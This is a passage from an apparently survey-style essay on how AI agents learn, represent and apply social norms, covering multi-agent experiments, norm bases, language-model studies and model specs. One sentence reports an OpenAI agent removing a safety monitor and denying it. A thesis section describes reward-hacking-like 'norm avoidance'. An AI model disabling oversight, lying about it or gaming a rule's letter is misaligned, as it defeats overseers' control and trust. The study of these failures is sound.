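The researchers then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that believed in almost no norms. The rule against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A young cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from, whereas every agent demonstrated the prohibitions. The agents in this experiment also drew a new set of norms to obey every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through, which gave young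 agents even less to learn from.

In a final experiment, three learners started with no norms but converged on some because each took the others' tentative compliance as evidence of a norm. Many of these norms were useless, such as not moving while facing east.

These agents never sanctioned each other. They complied because their designers had given them a built-in penalty for violations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that this is often reasonable for machines, since designers can supply the motive to comply and leave the machine to learn the norms. They add that sanctions would provide both evidence of a norm and a reason to follow it. The learner also had advantages a hospital robot would lack, since it could see everything the others did, had a good idea of what they wanted, and already had the right norms on its list of 68 possibilities.

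### Learning from what people say

A newcomer can also learn norms from what people say about them, as the system in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) does. Like Olson's later program, it separates the behavior, the context and the judgement in each sentence. It also has a slot for how common the behavior is. "You should not eat on the bus" fills the slot for acceptability, and "People rarely eat on the bus" fills the slot for frequency. Because the slots are separate, the system can learn that cheating is both common and impermissible.

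"Should", "must" and plain commands make a behavior obligatory, while "should not" and "do not" make it impermissible. "Can" and "may" make it optional, on the assumption that a speaker who thought it obligatory would have said so.

Speakers contradict each other, so Olson and Forbus combine the statements using Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of pooling evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted. They give each statement a weight of 0.9 and leave 0.1 uncommitted, since no speaker is completely reliable. Each possible answer then gets a range, from the weight that supports it to the weight that doesn't contradict it.

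In one example, a bus driver says that passengers may eat on the bus. Two friends say not to, a stranger says passengers should, and a sign says they may. After the driver's statement alone, the range for "permissible" is 0.9 to 1. After all five statements, "optional" and "impermissible" each have a range of 0.47 to 0.48, and "obligatory" is at about 0.04.

Such narrow ranges partly reflect how the method handles conflict, rather than solid knowledge. It multiplies the speakers' weights, discards every combination in which they contradict each other (here, 99.8% of the total), and scales up what remains. It also gives the stranger as much weight as the driver, who can put passengers off the bus. Somebody who had heard all five speakers would probably ask the driver again, and some communities have courts or committees that declare what is allowed.

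Dempster-Shafer theory is more useful for ambiguous evidence. Olson and Forbus imagine a child in a restaurant who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone objecting. Throwing them might be optional there or even expected, and a learner using the theory can put weight on "optional or expected" without dividing it between the two. Their system didn't yet use this feature, because it learned only from explicit statements.

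They tested the system on 100 simple sentences that state a norm and 135 that don't, such as "Karli yelled in the library". It recognized all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. The questions covered the same sentences, so the test measured whether the system understood its teachers, not whether the teachers were right. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could now translate much more varied text, such as legal documents, into formal norms, or could supply a learner's starting beliefs.

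### Rules without an obvious use

Many real norms do no obvious good, so a learner that rejects "don't move while facing east" as useless might reject real norms for the same reason. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from research on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire, and keep the arrows warm in smoke until they store them. Ethnographers recorded nine foraging trips on which the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They shot most of their game with a shotgun.

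A machine that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might keep only the steps that make an arrow fly, which would break Awá norms. One Awá man makes his arrows differently, with bright feathers and shafts 2.3 meters long. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the village. Their reaction is much better evidence of a norm than whether the feathers are useful.

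Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, and silly if it doesn't. They chose the word "silly" to provoke, and stress that such rules can mean a great deal to those who follow them. They argue that silly rules can benefit a group by helping members see whether anyone is still enforcing norms.

In their model, a group consists of punishers, who act against every violation they witness, and non-punishers, who never do. In each encounter, a possible rule-breaker faces a victim and a bystander, and obeys the rule only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members don't know how many punishers there are, and they can leave the group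 at any time for a payoff of 0.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of a group are punishers, but a false rumor has left one member as pessimistic as if she had met two punishers and four non-punishers. She puts the share of punishers at 2/6, or 33%. If the group has only important rules, her next encounter will probably raise the estimate to 3/7, or 43%, which still looks like a losing bet. If nine encounters over silly rules, in which she risks little, also take place in that period, she will see about eight punishers out of ten and raise her estimate to 10/16, or 63%.

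The simulations, with groups of 100, fit this reasoning. After a false scare about enforcement, groups with many silly rules that imposed little burden kept more of their members. When enforcement really had broken down, such groups collapsed sooner, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count as an advantage because members stopped relying on protection that no longer existed. The burden does have to be small. When punishers lost 0.02 per encounter by showing that they were punishers, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. If 95% of encounters fall under silly rules, that loss adds up to 0.40 for every encounter that matters.

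The argument depends on each punisher enforcing every rule. A villager who mocks bright feathers might still ignore a theft, in which case the mockery would reveal little about whether the village protects property. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, without testing it, that someone who enforces one rule will also enforce the others. A later paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), applied the idea to reinforcement learning agents and found that silly rules helped them learn both to enforce norms and to comply with them.

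Either way, a newcomer can't use usefulness to tell norms from noise. It has to notice what people enforce.

### Learning from silence

In work from October 2026, Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models can infer the rules of an unfamiliar community. They wrote 48 arbitrary norms about how to phrase a message. Some required a check mark, a greeting or fewer than 30 words. Others required made-up words, such as "klomble" at the end of every message or "plok" instead of "therefore". Because no community follows these norms, a model could not have learned them as norms in training.

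Each norm governed a small group of agents that discussed hard exam questions. Two agents running GPT-5 Nano knew the norm, but a newcomer running Gemma 3 4B, a small model, did not. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their answers and reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, each replied only "No response." People often sanction each other this way, by ignoring someone without explaining why. Each run had 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion per question. The newcomer mostly watched at first and took part more as the run went on.

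Even with a record of its last ten discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, was also largely unable to learn the norms this way. But nobody had told these agents that a norm existed. They were instructed only to look for constructive ways to restart the dialogue if others would not engage.

The researchers then added a normative module, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

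- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble those of the established agents.
- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in a sentence or two and then applies the description.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with messages that met with silence, and looks for the difference.
- Theory of Mind estimates what each established agent believes the norm to be and how strongly that agent enforces it, and combines the estimates into one rule.

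All of the modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average, even though it never tries to state a rule. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models compared, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. Some of the gain probably comes from the modules' instructions, which, except in Direct Edit, mention that the other agents follow a hidden norm or criterion.

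The type of norm also mattered. The modules included a required check mark 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. Language models have trouble counting words even when they know the rule, so part of this failure comes from counting rather than from misunderstanding the community. A stranger difference is that, with Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B learned to begin with "gramblix" 62% of the time but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

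### Copying habits along with the norm

People in real communities also have personal habits. Wynn and colleagues gave some of the established agents habits that the group didn't enforce, such as using a star symbol or the word "velmish". The newcomers copied both the norm and the habits, though a competent newcomer would copy only the norm. Those that followed the norm most often also copied the most habits. The modules that compare accepted and rejected messages did somewhat better but didn't solve the problem.

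Some modules wrote down the rule they had inferred, so the researchers could see where they went wrong. In one group, the only norm was to include a lightning bolt. The module identified this norm but also required a star and the words "velmish" and "side", and it made up a purpose for each, such as using stars for secondary points. In another group, the norm was to include a star, but the module inferred that the rule was to say "velmish".

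A newcomer that can't tell which of its hosts' habits matter may reasonably copy them all, since adopting a few harmless ones does little damage. To give copying a clear drawback, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told it and its module about the limit, and gave the established agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copied these would have little room left for the norm or the answer.

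Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, and both fell by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models kept copying even when it hurt their performance. That is the most likely explanation, especially since the newcomers that had copied most before also tended to lose the most. But a sonnet in every transcript might also make a lightning bolt harder to notice, and the fall in scores alone isn't enough to tell the two effects apart.

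Children also copy pointless actions, a tendency that psychologists call over-imitation. Wynn and colleagues draw on research suggesting that children do this because they take the actions to be norms. If an adult taps a box twice before opening it, a child may conclude that this is how people open boxes here. But children are selective. A 2016 study by Keupp and colleagues found that preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying meant a material loss. The language models were not selective in this way. The comparison is loose, since the models had to find a hidden rule in a debate about exam questions and the children did not, but it suggests that over-imitation need not be a sign of incompetence.

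The study supports narrower conclusions than its claims about language models in general. The newcomer was a small model, and most of the modules ran on small models too. Gemma 4 31B followed norms about twice as often as the other two, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better. The link between following and copying gives some reason to doubt this. All the norms concerned the format of text. Nobody was hurt or offended when the newcomer broke one, so it lacked the evidence from consequences that helps people at an ice-cream stand. The study also tested only one newcomer, in a group whose norms never changed.

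Wynn and colleagues suggest that agents need to work out whether the group would still have punished a message if one feature had been different. A newcomer could find out by dropping the star from one message and "velmish" from the next, and seeing whether the others still replied. Testing features this way would also protect it from picking up its peers' bad conduct, unless the group enforced that conduct too. A wrong guess in a debate loses the newcomer one reply, but a hospital robot that tested norms this way would sooner or later drop one that protected a patient.

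## Whether norms need to be represented explicitly

If a hospital robot drops a norm that protected a patient, the staff will want to know which norm it was and restore it without changing anything else the robot does. With a norm base, they can look it up. With a robot that has only learned to behave well, there may be nothing to look up. Many researchers who build norm bases therefore argue that machines should store norms as separate items. Their argument has two premises:

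1. An agent among people must be able to say which norm it followed, notice when two norms conflict, and accept a correction to a single norm.
2. Only an agent that holds norms as separate items can do these things.

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) made an early version of this argument against inverse reinforcement learning in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*. Someone who asks a robot why it is standing in line may want to hear that it needs a ticket, or that this is how lines work. A system that only infers preferences from behavior can't give the second answer, because it doesn't represent the norm explicitly. Malle and colleagues add that such a system can report only that its action was the "best" one, which might reflect a habit or a desire instead of a norm. It also can't recognize a conflict between norms, because it has none to compare.

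### Whether good behavior is enough

One could reply that a robot that always behaves well doesn't need to explain its behavior. People follow many norms they can't state, such as how far to stand from a stranger, and other people don't think less of them for it.

Arnold and Scheutz (2023) answer this objection in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*. An agent that fails to take the best action loses some reward, but one that fails to meet an obligation may break the law. A learner that doesn't distinguish the two can't identify which of its failures matter. It will also struggle in situations it has never observed. In their example, a distracted pedestrian is about to step in front of a truck. A robot that has seldom seen anyone push another person has no reason to push the pedestrian out of the way, although saving the pedestrian obviously overrides the norm against pushing.

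Explanations also help people predict what a machine will do next. If a care-home robot enters a bedroom uninvited and explains that the resident might have fallen, staff can expect it to knock and wait otherwise. Arnold and colleagues therefore want an agent to report both what it did and what it would have done in other circumstances.

Correction is the most urgent of the three abilities. Arnold and Scheutz imagine a supermarket manager who tells a cleaning robot to move to another aisle because a spill has made the current one unsafe. The robot has no time to learn by practicing on the spill, so it has to take in one new consideration immediately and otherwise carry on as before.

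So the first premise is convincing for machines that can hurt people or whose conduct someone is accountable for, but much less so for a vacuum cleaner that keeps out of people's way, since few owners would ask it to state the norm it follows.

### Language models can already state norms

Scheutz and Little defend the second premise in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that implicit learners represent only choices between actions, so "norm conflict" makes no sense for these learners, and they can't genuinely explain what they do.

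This is fair to the systems that Arnold and colleagues had in mind in 2017. Their paper describes a simulated shop with a trinket that costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent. An agent caught stealing it loses 100. Buying the trinket gains the agent 30, and stealing it gains 60 − 100p on average, where p is the chance of getting caught. If p is below about 30%, an ordinary reinforcement learner learns to steal, and a second system that infers its reward from watching the first will learn to steal too. Inspecting the second system would reveal a high score for walking out with the trinket, but no rule about theft.

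A system that represented norms explicitly would still have concluded that people may take things without paying if it assumed the shoplifters were following the local norms. But that conclusion would be on a list, where the shopkeeper could find and delete it.

Scheutz and Little add that some norms depend on the past. A shopper may leave with a carton of milk only if she has paid for it, and a reward based only on the situation as she leaves doesn't capture this unless its designer included payment. This is less of a problem for a language model, which can use a record of the whole shopping trip.

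Language models are the main difficulty for the second premise. Without a norm base, they can name the norm against entering a bedroom uninvited, point out that it conflicts with checking on a silent resident, and accept a user's statement that people keep their shoes on in this house. If these three abilities only require producing the right words, the second premise is false.

Its defenders can reply that stating a norm counts only if that norm guides the action. This condition matters because an agent that gives a false account of what it did can't be relied on to say why it did it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that one of OpenAI's agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, though one incident doesn't show how often this happens.

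### How to test whether a stated norm guides an action

Suppose a language model controls a care-home robot. The robot stays out of a bedroom and explains that nobody should go in without knocking and getting an answer. That may be the reason, or the robot may avoid all closed doors. The staff could find out by leaving the door open while the resident is asleep. If the robot goes in, the norm it stated was probably not what kept it out before.

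The staff could also withdraw the norm. Suppose they tell the robot that everyone in this home goes in after two knocks, and it then enters after 80% of unanswered knocks instead of 5% (all figures here are invented). The norm then has a large effect on what the robot does. But suppose the robot also becomes more likely to read residents' letters, doing so in 12% of cases instead of 1%. The staff have then unintentionally weakened a second norm. A good test of single-norm correction has to measure both rates.

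It also matters when the robot states its norms, because after acting it can choose whichever norm best fits what it did. If it has to state them in advance, including for cases where following a norm would slow down its task, the staff can compare its answers with its conduct.

A planner with explicit norms does better on these tests because of its design. Kasenberg and Scheutz's simulated vacuum cleaner incurs a known penalty for suspending each norm, so its designers can trace a decision to the norms behind it. But the trace stops at the labels that describe the room. If the software that detects speech mistakes a radio for a person, the robot will correctly cite the norm against interrupting even though no one is talking. The norms' effects also aren't independent, even though the norms are stored separately. In the earlier care-home example, a slight change to the value of one norm made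 the robot open the door.

### NORMCRAFT

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives norms to a language model as text. One model, the norm generator, reads a situation and writes down the cultural norms that apply. A second model, the responder, receives those norms and answers the user. The researchers never retrain the responder. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and with the norms added, the responder also recommends suitable clothing.

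To train the generator, Zhang and colleagues started with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For 340 of them, another language model wrote three scenes: one where nobody has acted yet, one where somebody follows the norm, and one where somebody breaks it. For a norm of taking off one's shoes indoors, a guest might be on the way to the house, leave her shoes at the door, or walk in with them on. The generator had to produce the same norm for all three scenes, so it couldn't just describe what people did. Each of the other 270 norms had only a scene where somebody breaks it, with an explanation of what was wrong.

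The main test used 483 questions about local customs and laws from SafeWorld, a collection that comes with reference norms. Another language model scored the answers for coverage and faithfulness. Coverage is the share of answers that include at least one claim matching the reference norms. Faithfulness is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match those norms.

| What the responder had to go on | Coverage | Faithfulness |
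|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Its own reasoning, written out first | 57.6% | 37.7% |
| Norms looked up in the training collection by keyword | 50.9% | 30.8% |
| Norms from the generator before its special training | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain in coverage came from having a separate model write norms down at all. The special training added only about four points to coverage, though it added ten to faithfulness. When people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, an untrained generator shown three examples got 75% coverage and the trained one got 73%, which is effectively a tie with so few questions.

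Part of the gain probably comes from the generator's size, since it was more than twice as large as the responder in this test. The trained generator helped all 14 responders that Zhang and colleagues tried, but helped the smallest ones most.

Looking up norms in a stored list didn't help on SafeWorld, and it cut coverage from 81% to 45% on a second set of questions. The list may not have contained the norms these questions needed, but the results still suggest that a norm base isn't useful just because it is large.

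These results show that written norms change what a language model says, because the responder was the same with and without them, but they don't show that the norms a model cites on its own are the ones that guide it. They also concern advice, and a model that recommends modest clothing gives up nothing by following a norm.

NORMCRAFT is also only partly explicit. Anyone can read the norms, and could delete one, before the responder uses them. But the generator writes new norms each time from what it has learned. If it keeps producing a wrong norm, there is no stored entry to delete, so somebody has to filter its output or retrain it.

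### Exceptions, and norms without words

The oldest objection to explicit rules is that their exceptions never end. A driver should wait at a red light, but not if the light is broken or a police officer waves the car through. Customers should stay in line, but not when the fire alarm goes off. Two adults should stop telling crude jokes when they walk into an elementary school, but perhaps not if they are there in summer to repair the roof. The first two examples and most of the third come from Arnold and Scheutz, who favor explicit norms but concede that even a heavily qualified rule may not capture what people mean by it.

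Staff can add exceptions to a norm base as they come up, as with the robot in the patient's room. People who build norm bases can also argue that a system that learns from examples needs examples of the exceptions, and that some exceptions, such as a fire in a supermarket, are rare. This second argument was stronger before language models, which are trained on a great deal of writing about fires and broken traffic lights.

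Norms that nobody can put into words, such as how far to stand from a stranger, are harder to capture in rules. One answer is to put "keep a comfortable distance" in the norm base and have a network trained on how people move supply the distance. Arnold and Scheutz suggest something similar for hospital corridors, where a system that learns from patterns might pick up how people walk past each other. The staff could then read and change the rule, but not what the network has learned about comfortable distances. That seems acceptable for distances, since anyone who finds the robot too close can tell it to move back.

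### The spirit of a norm

In 2019, a delivery robot in Pittsburgh stopped at a crosswalk and blocked the curb ramp, so a person in a wheelchair couldn't get off the street. Arnold and Scheutz use this case to argue that a norm has a spirit as well as a wording, meaning the largely unstated purposes and priorities that determine when the norm applies and what counts as following it. Waiting for the light is a good norm, but it exists partly to keep people safe, and a robot that traps somebody in the road defeats that purpose.

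People notice when someone follows the letter of a norm but not its spirit. For example, a moderator asks a man who keeps interrupting to stop talking. When she later invites him to comment, he shakes his head with his lips pressed shut, and everyone thinks he is being childish. Similarly, a shopper in the line for 12 items or fewer may have exactly 12 items, all of them giant cases of bottles. Neither has broken the rule, so people roll their eyes at them rather than fine them. The spirit of a norm is therefore difficult to learn from sanctions, because the signals are faint and the conduct technically complies.

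Arnold and Scheutz also criticize purely data-driven methods for this problem. As with the museum statues, watching people doesn't show why they never do something. They think learning from human feedback doesn't solve this. They ask how many comparisons it would take to teach a machine what "show her some respect" means, and whether 1,000 would be enough. When both options are bad, raters may have no sensible way to choose between them, and when norms conflict, raters may disagree because the right answer depends on reasons that a rating leaves out.

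They expected feedback to bring only small improvements. That looks too pessimistic for language models. The models described earlier, which closely predict American ratings of everyday behavior, would very probably recognize that the robot should have moved for the wheelchair. But recognizing this in a description is easier than moving out of the way in time, because the Pittsburgh robot first had to detect that it was the obstacle.

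Defenders of explicit rules can reply that a system could store each rule with its purpose, as in "wait for the light, so that everyone crosses safely". The system could then reason from the purpose in cases the rule doesn't mention. This doesn't settle how far the system may stretch the rule to serve its purpose, and Arnold and Scheutz offer no finished design. They compare a norm to a cluster of overlapping cases. For example, paying before leaving a shop may involve a counter, a scanner or a clerk with a table outside, and no single feature has to be present every time.

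Following the spirit of a norm can also make a robot easier to manipulate. Arnold and Scheutz cite a 1957 paper by Sykes and Matza on the excuses people make for breaking norms, such as that nobody got hurt or that a higher loyalty required it. A hospital robot that makes exceptions for good reasons will also hear many bad ones. Somebody who wants drugs from a locked cabinet will say that a patient urgently needs them, and a robot that never opens the cabinet without a code is much harder to persuade.

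### Learning rules by watching

Scheutz and Little combine explicit norms with reinforcement learning. Their agent first watches others perform a task, in this case shopping in a simulated supermarket. If everyone it has seen in a certain state takes the same action, it records that action as obligatory there. If they take different actions, it records each as permitted. It treats everything else as forbidden. It then practices the task using only permitted actions, which also leaves it much less to learn.

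The agent can also form more general rules. If two shoppers take different routes to the baskets and both pick one up, it concludes that a shopper must have a basket at some point, and later that the shopper must have paid at some point. Scheutz and Little report that the method learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and broke no norms in the supermarket task. The lack of violations is partly due to the design, because the agent has no opportunity to break a norm as long as the shoppers it watched behaved well and every action has its intended effect.

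The method shows why storing norms as separate items doesn't guarantee true explanations. If every shopper happened to turn left at the entrance because it was the shortest way, the agent would record a duty to turn left. If asked why it turned left, it could cite a clearly stated norm that doesn't exist. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligation" may only be the best action in that state. The agent would also never push the pedestrian out of the truck's way, since it treats anything it hasn't seen as forbidden.

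### The "Pinocchio" pipeline

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, compares a reinforcement learner to Pinocchio, who does whatever earns a reward, and gives it advisers in the role of Jiminy Cricket. Hand-written rules are easy to inspect but cope badly with large and uncertain environments, while learning systems adapt well but what they have learned is hard to inspect. In the thesis's design, called π-NoCCHIO, the learner works out how to do the task and the advisers judge whether it is breaking a norm.

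The advisers represent people with a stake in what the agent does, and they reason with formal argumentation, a method that represents arguments as points in a graph and marks which ones attack which. For example, a taxi may have a norm against speeding. The argument "there is a badly injured passenger on board" attacks the norm, but "an ambulance is already alongside" attacks that argument, so the norm applies again. A designer can add an exception, or an exception to an exception, without rewriting the norm.

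Alcaraz trained agents in several versions of a simulated taxi task and tracked how much reward they earned and how many violations they committed. Because writing all these arguments by hand takes a lot of work, the thesis also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. Alcaraz compared the algorithm's accuracy with that of a standard statistical classifier, and separately examined the algorithm's explanations for individual cases. These tests measure whether an agent complies with its advisers and whether the extracted arguments fit the data, but not whether the advisers' norms are good.

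The reinforcement learner could also exploit explicit exceptions. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. If the taxi may speed with an injured passenger on board, a late taxi might learn to look for an injured passenger so that it can speed without breaking the norm as written. Because the norm's conditions are so precise, the learner can follow the letter of the norm while violating its spirit.

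Alcaraz tested several remedies in situations that varied in three ways: whether the agent itself or something else switched the norm off, whether the agent could have reached its goal while fully complying, and whether it had a second goal that required switching the norm off. The second goal matters because a taxi whose job includes collecting injured people isn't cheating when it switches the norm off by collecting one.

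### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models also write principles down, but mostly use the text for training. Anthropic introduced an influential early method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method as guiding a model's behavior with a written "constitution" and making the values behind that behavior more transparent.

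In the original method, the model answers a request, criticizes its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers train it on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace some of the human ratings used to train a reward model. Given a principle about consideration for the bereaved, the model would pick the sober condolence card over the joke about the dead man's driving, and no one would have to rate the two.

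The principles are explicit for the people who write and read them, but training turns them into many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, so the model does not represent them explicitly. Deleting a sentence from the document does not change the model until developers retrain it, and retraining may also change other behavior. Developers can also give the model the text while it works, as NORMCRAFT does with its norms, which makes it easier to correct a single norm.

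OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. Apart from an introductory overview, the *Model Spec* (2025) consisted of direct instructions to the model. Earlier versions went into detail about style, including a warm tone, neat bullet points and concise code, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The most basic is staying faithful to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it made the revision as a whole because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance. A single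 rule about bullet points, for example, can't suit both an engineer who wants a checklist and a widower who wants to talk. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired this guidance to let style adapt to what people prefer.

The revision kept rules, including firm safety boundaries and some strong defaults, such as approaching questions objectively, and added a default of following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar in practice to the old version and still a set of rules of action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character. Mowshowitz welcomes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, but objects that OpenAI treated "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style. Mowshowitz also thinks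 many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

The new text also limits how far a model may go in following the spirit of a request. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can mention that the user may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. Deciding what users "really" want without asking them creates a risk that following their instructions literally does not.

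OpenAI's choice isn't evidence that judgment works better than rules. The company says its models don't yet fully reflect the document, and it is still exploring ways to train them on the new values.

### Where explicit rules are worth having

Not every norm needs to be represented explicitly, because language models can do much of what supporters of explicit representation say requires a norm base. Storing norms as separate items is most useful where a mistake can do serious harm, where somebody has to answer for the machine's conduct, and where people have a motive to argue the machine out of a rule. It also suits rules that change overnight or apply in only one place. If a hospital starts requiring masks on Monday, adding one line to the norm base is much safer than relying on the robot to notice the change.

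Stated rules are least useful for tone, timing, tact and distance, where the cases vary too much for any wording to cover. They may also add little when an agent must fit in with a group whose rules nobody has explained, since the design that did best on average in *Reading the Room* did not involve stating any rules.

Most real jobs need both explicit norms and implicit ones learned from people. A care-home robot could store "do not enter without an answer unless someone may be hurt" as a rule that staff can read and change, and use what it has learned from people to decide how loudly to knock at eight in the morning.

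## How an agent can tell which norms apply

A care-home robot may have a rule against entering a bedroom when no one answers, unless someone may be hurt. The rule only helps if the robot can tell when someone may be hurt. It also has to know whether the door leads to a bedroom or a linen cupboard, and whether the woman waving it in is a nurse or a confused neighbor.

Malle and colleagues count the agent's own role as part of the context. In their early work, 95% of the norms people named fitted only one scene, so an agent that mistook a boardroom for a restaurant would bring up many wrong norms.

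An agent can recognize the objects in a context more easily than the relations, such as the fact that the man in the chair is waiting for the woman at the desk. Some relations become clear only over several minutes. In 2019, Malle and colleagues considered this kind of recognition beyond the ability of machines.

### The whole scene or its parts

Malle and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to find the norms that apply, though nobody knows which one people use. The agent can gather features until one kind of scene becomes likely, and then activate all the norms for that scene. Or it can react to each feature separately, so that a phone on a table activates the norm against taking other people's phones, wherever the table is. The second method relies on the right features occurring together in the world.

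The two methods usually agree, but they can come apart. Suppose some residents of a care home are putting on a play in the lounge, and a robot is trying to work out what is going on (all the numbers here are invented). It starts with a 5% chance that the lounge is hosting a performance. Chairs in rows are 18 times as likely at a performance as on an ordinary afternoon, and costumes are 80 times as likely. If the two clues are independent, the odds become

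(0.05 / 0.95) × 18 × 80 ≈ 76 to 1,

or about 98.7%. The robot activates the norms for a play, which are to keep quiet and stay off the stage.

A man then clutches his chest and falls to the floor. People collapse more often in plays than on ordinary afternoons, say 20 times as often, so the odds that the robot is watching a play rise to about 1,500 to 1. This makes the robot less inclined to help, which is fine if the man is an actor but not if he is in the audience. A robot that reacts to single features would call for help as soon as it saw a person on the floor, so it would get help for an audience member but would also interrupt the play when an actor performed a death scene.

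The relevant fact is where the man was when he fell, which is a relation between two features. Malle and colleagues suggest using the methods to correct each other. A few norms activated by single features narrow down what the scene might be, and the agent then looks for signs that would confirm or rule out its best guess. For example, the robot could check whether the other actors are carrying on with their lines. If a robot works in only one kind of place, its designers can also give it a list of likely contexts and the signs of each.

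### Norms tied to settings and roles

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of about 155,000 norms, each stored with the situation it belongs to. Its descriptions of situations draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theater. A situation has a setting, such as a restaurant, and an environment, which includes the time of day, the crowd and the country. The people in it have roles, attributes such as age, and things they are already doing. Drinking coffee is encouraged for a customer in a café, but not for a barista working there or for a child in a classroom.

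Earlier collections were mostly built by starting from a situation and asking what people should do in it. For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues instead gave annotators a setting and a behavior, and asked when that behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected from the dentist and from a patient who is checking in. This method brings out exceptions that people would rarely think to mention. Delphi, the system that gives moral verdicts, labeled yelling inappropriate, while NormBank has an entry for yelling by guests on a roller coaster.

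The norms for each part of a situation don't reliably predict the norm for the whole. It is usually okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. A system that checked the role and the activity separately would wrongly allow the last case. It has to learn how norms apply to combinations, because there are far too many to store. NormBank has 129 settings, 404 features of the environment and 578 personal attributes. Taking one of each gives about 30 million combinations, before any roles or behaviors are added, and the annotators described about 70,000 situations. Ziems and colleagues trained language models to add more situations.

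NormBank describes situations more carefully than it labels the behavior in them. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, and "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is merely rare. Ordering black coffee where everyone takes milk could therefore get the same label as jumping the queue. Outside raters also judged only about half of the entries to be fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in experience. One annotator knew that Cambodians honor their ancestors at New Year, and another, who didn't, marked the practice as unexpected.

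### Reading a situation from video

NormBank describes its situations in words, so somebody has already recognized what is going on. A robot has to work that out from camera images. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can do this. The test has 1,853 questions about 1,077 short videos filmed with wearable cameras. For each question, the model chose from five options what the wearer should do next, and then chose the best reason. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. The best answer is for the wearer to get to dry ground first, rather than step straight in or keep well away.

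The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the reason right 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video, the model scored 22.1%, so it was using information from the video. Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks and attributed more than 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and less than 25% to perception.

Some mistakes don't fit well under either perception or norms, because they are failures to recognize a context. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one scene for a leg-press exercise and chose to help with the lift. Another model, working from a written description of a video, mistook housework for entertainment and missed that the women needed help. A model can identify every object in a room and know the norms for housework and for exercise, and still be wrong about which of the two is going on.

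Part of the gap between models and people also comes from how Rezaei and colleagues built the test. They removed questions that models could answer without the video, which lowers the models' scores, and they had two people check every answer, which favors people. The 53.7% figure is for models from early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Some of EgoNormia's labels are also doubtful. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reused videos from the same source and found that people often disagreed with the labels, mostly because they gave too little weight to safety and coordination. In a video of somebody mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer is to rake up the clippings, but the new annotators thought the person should finish mowing the strip.

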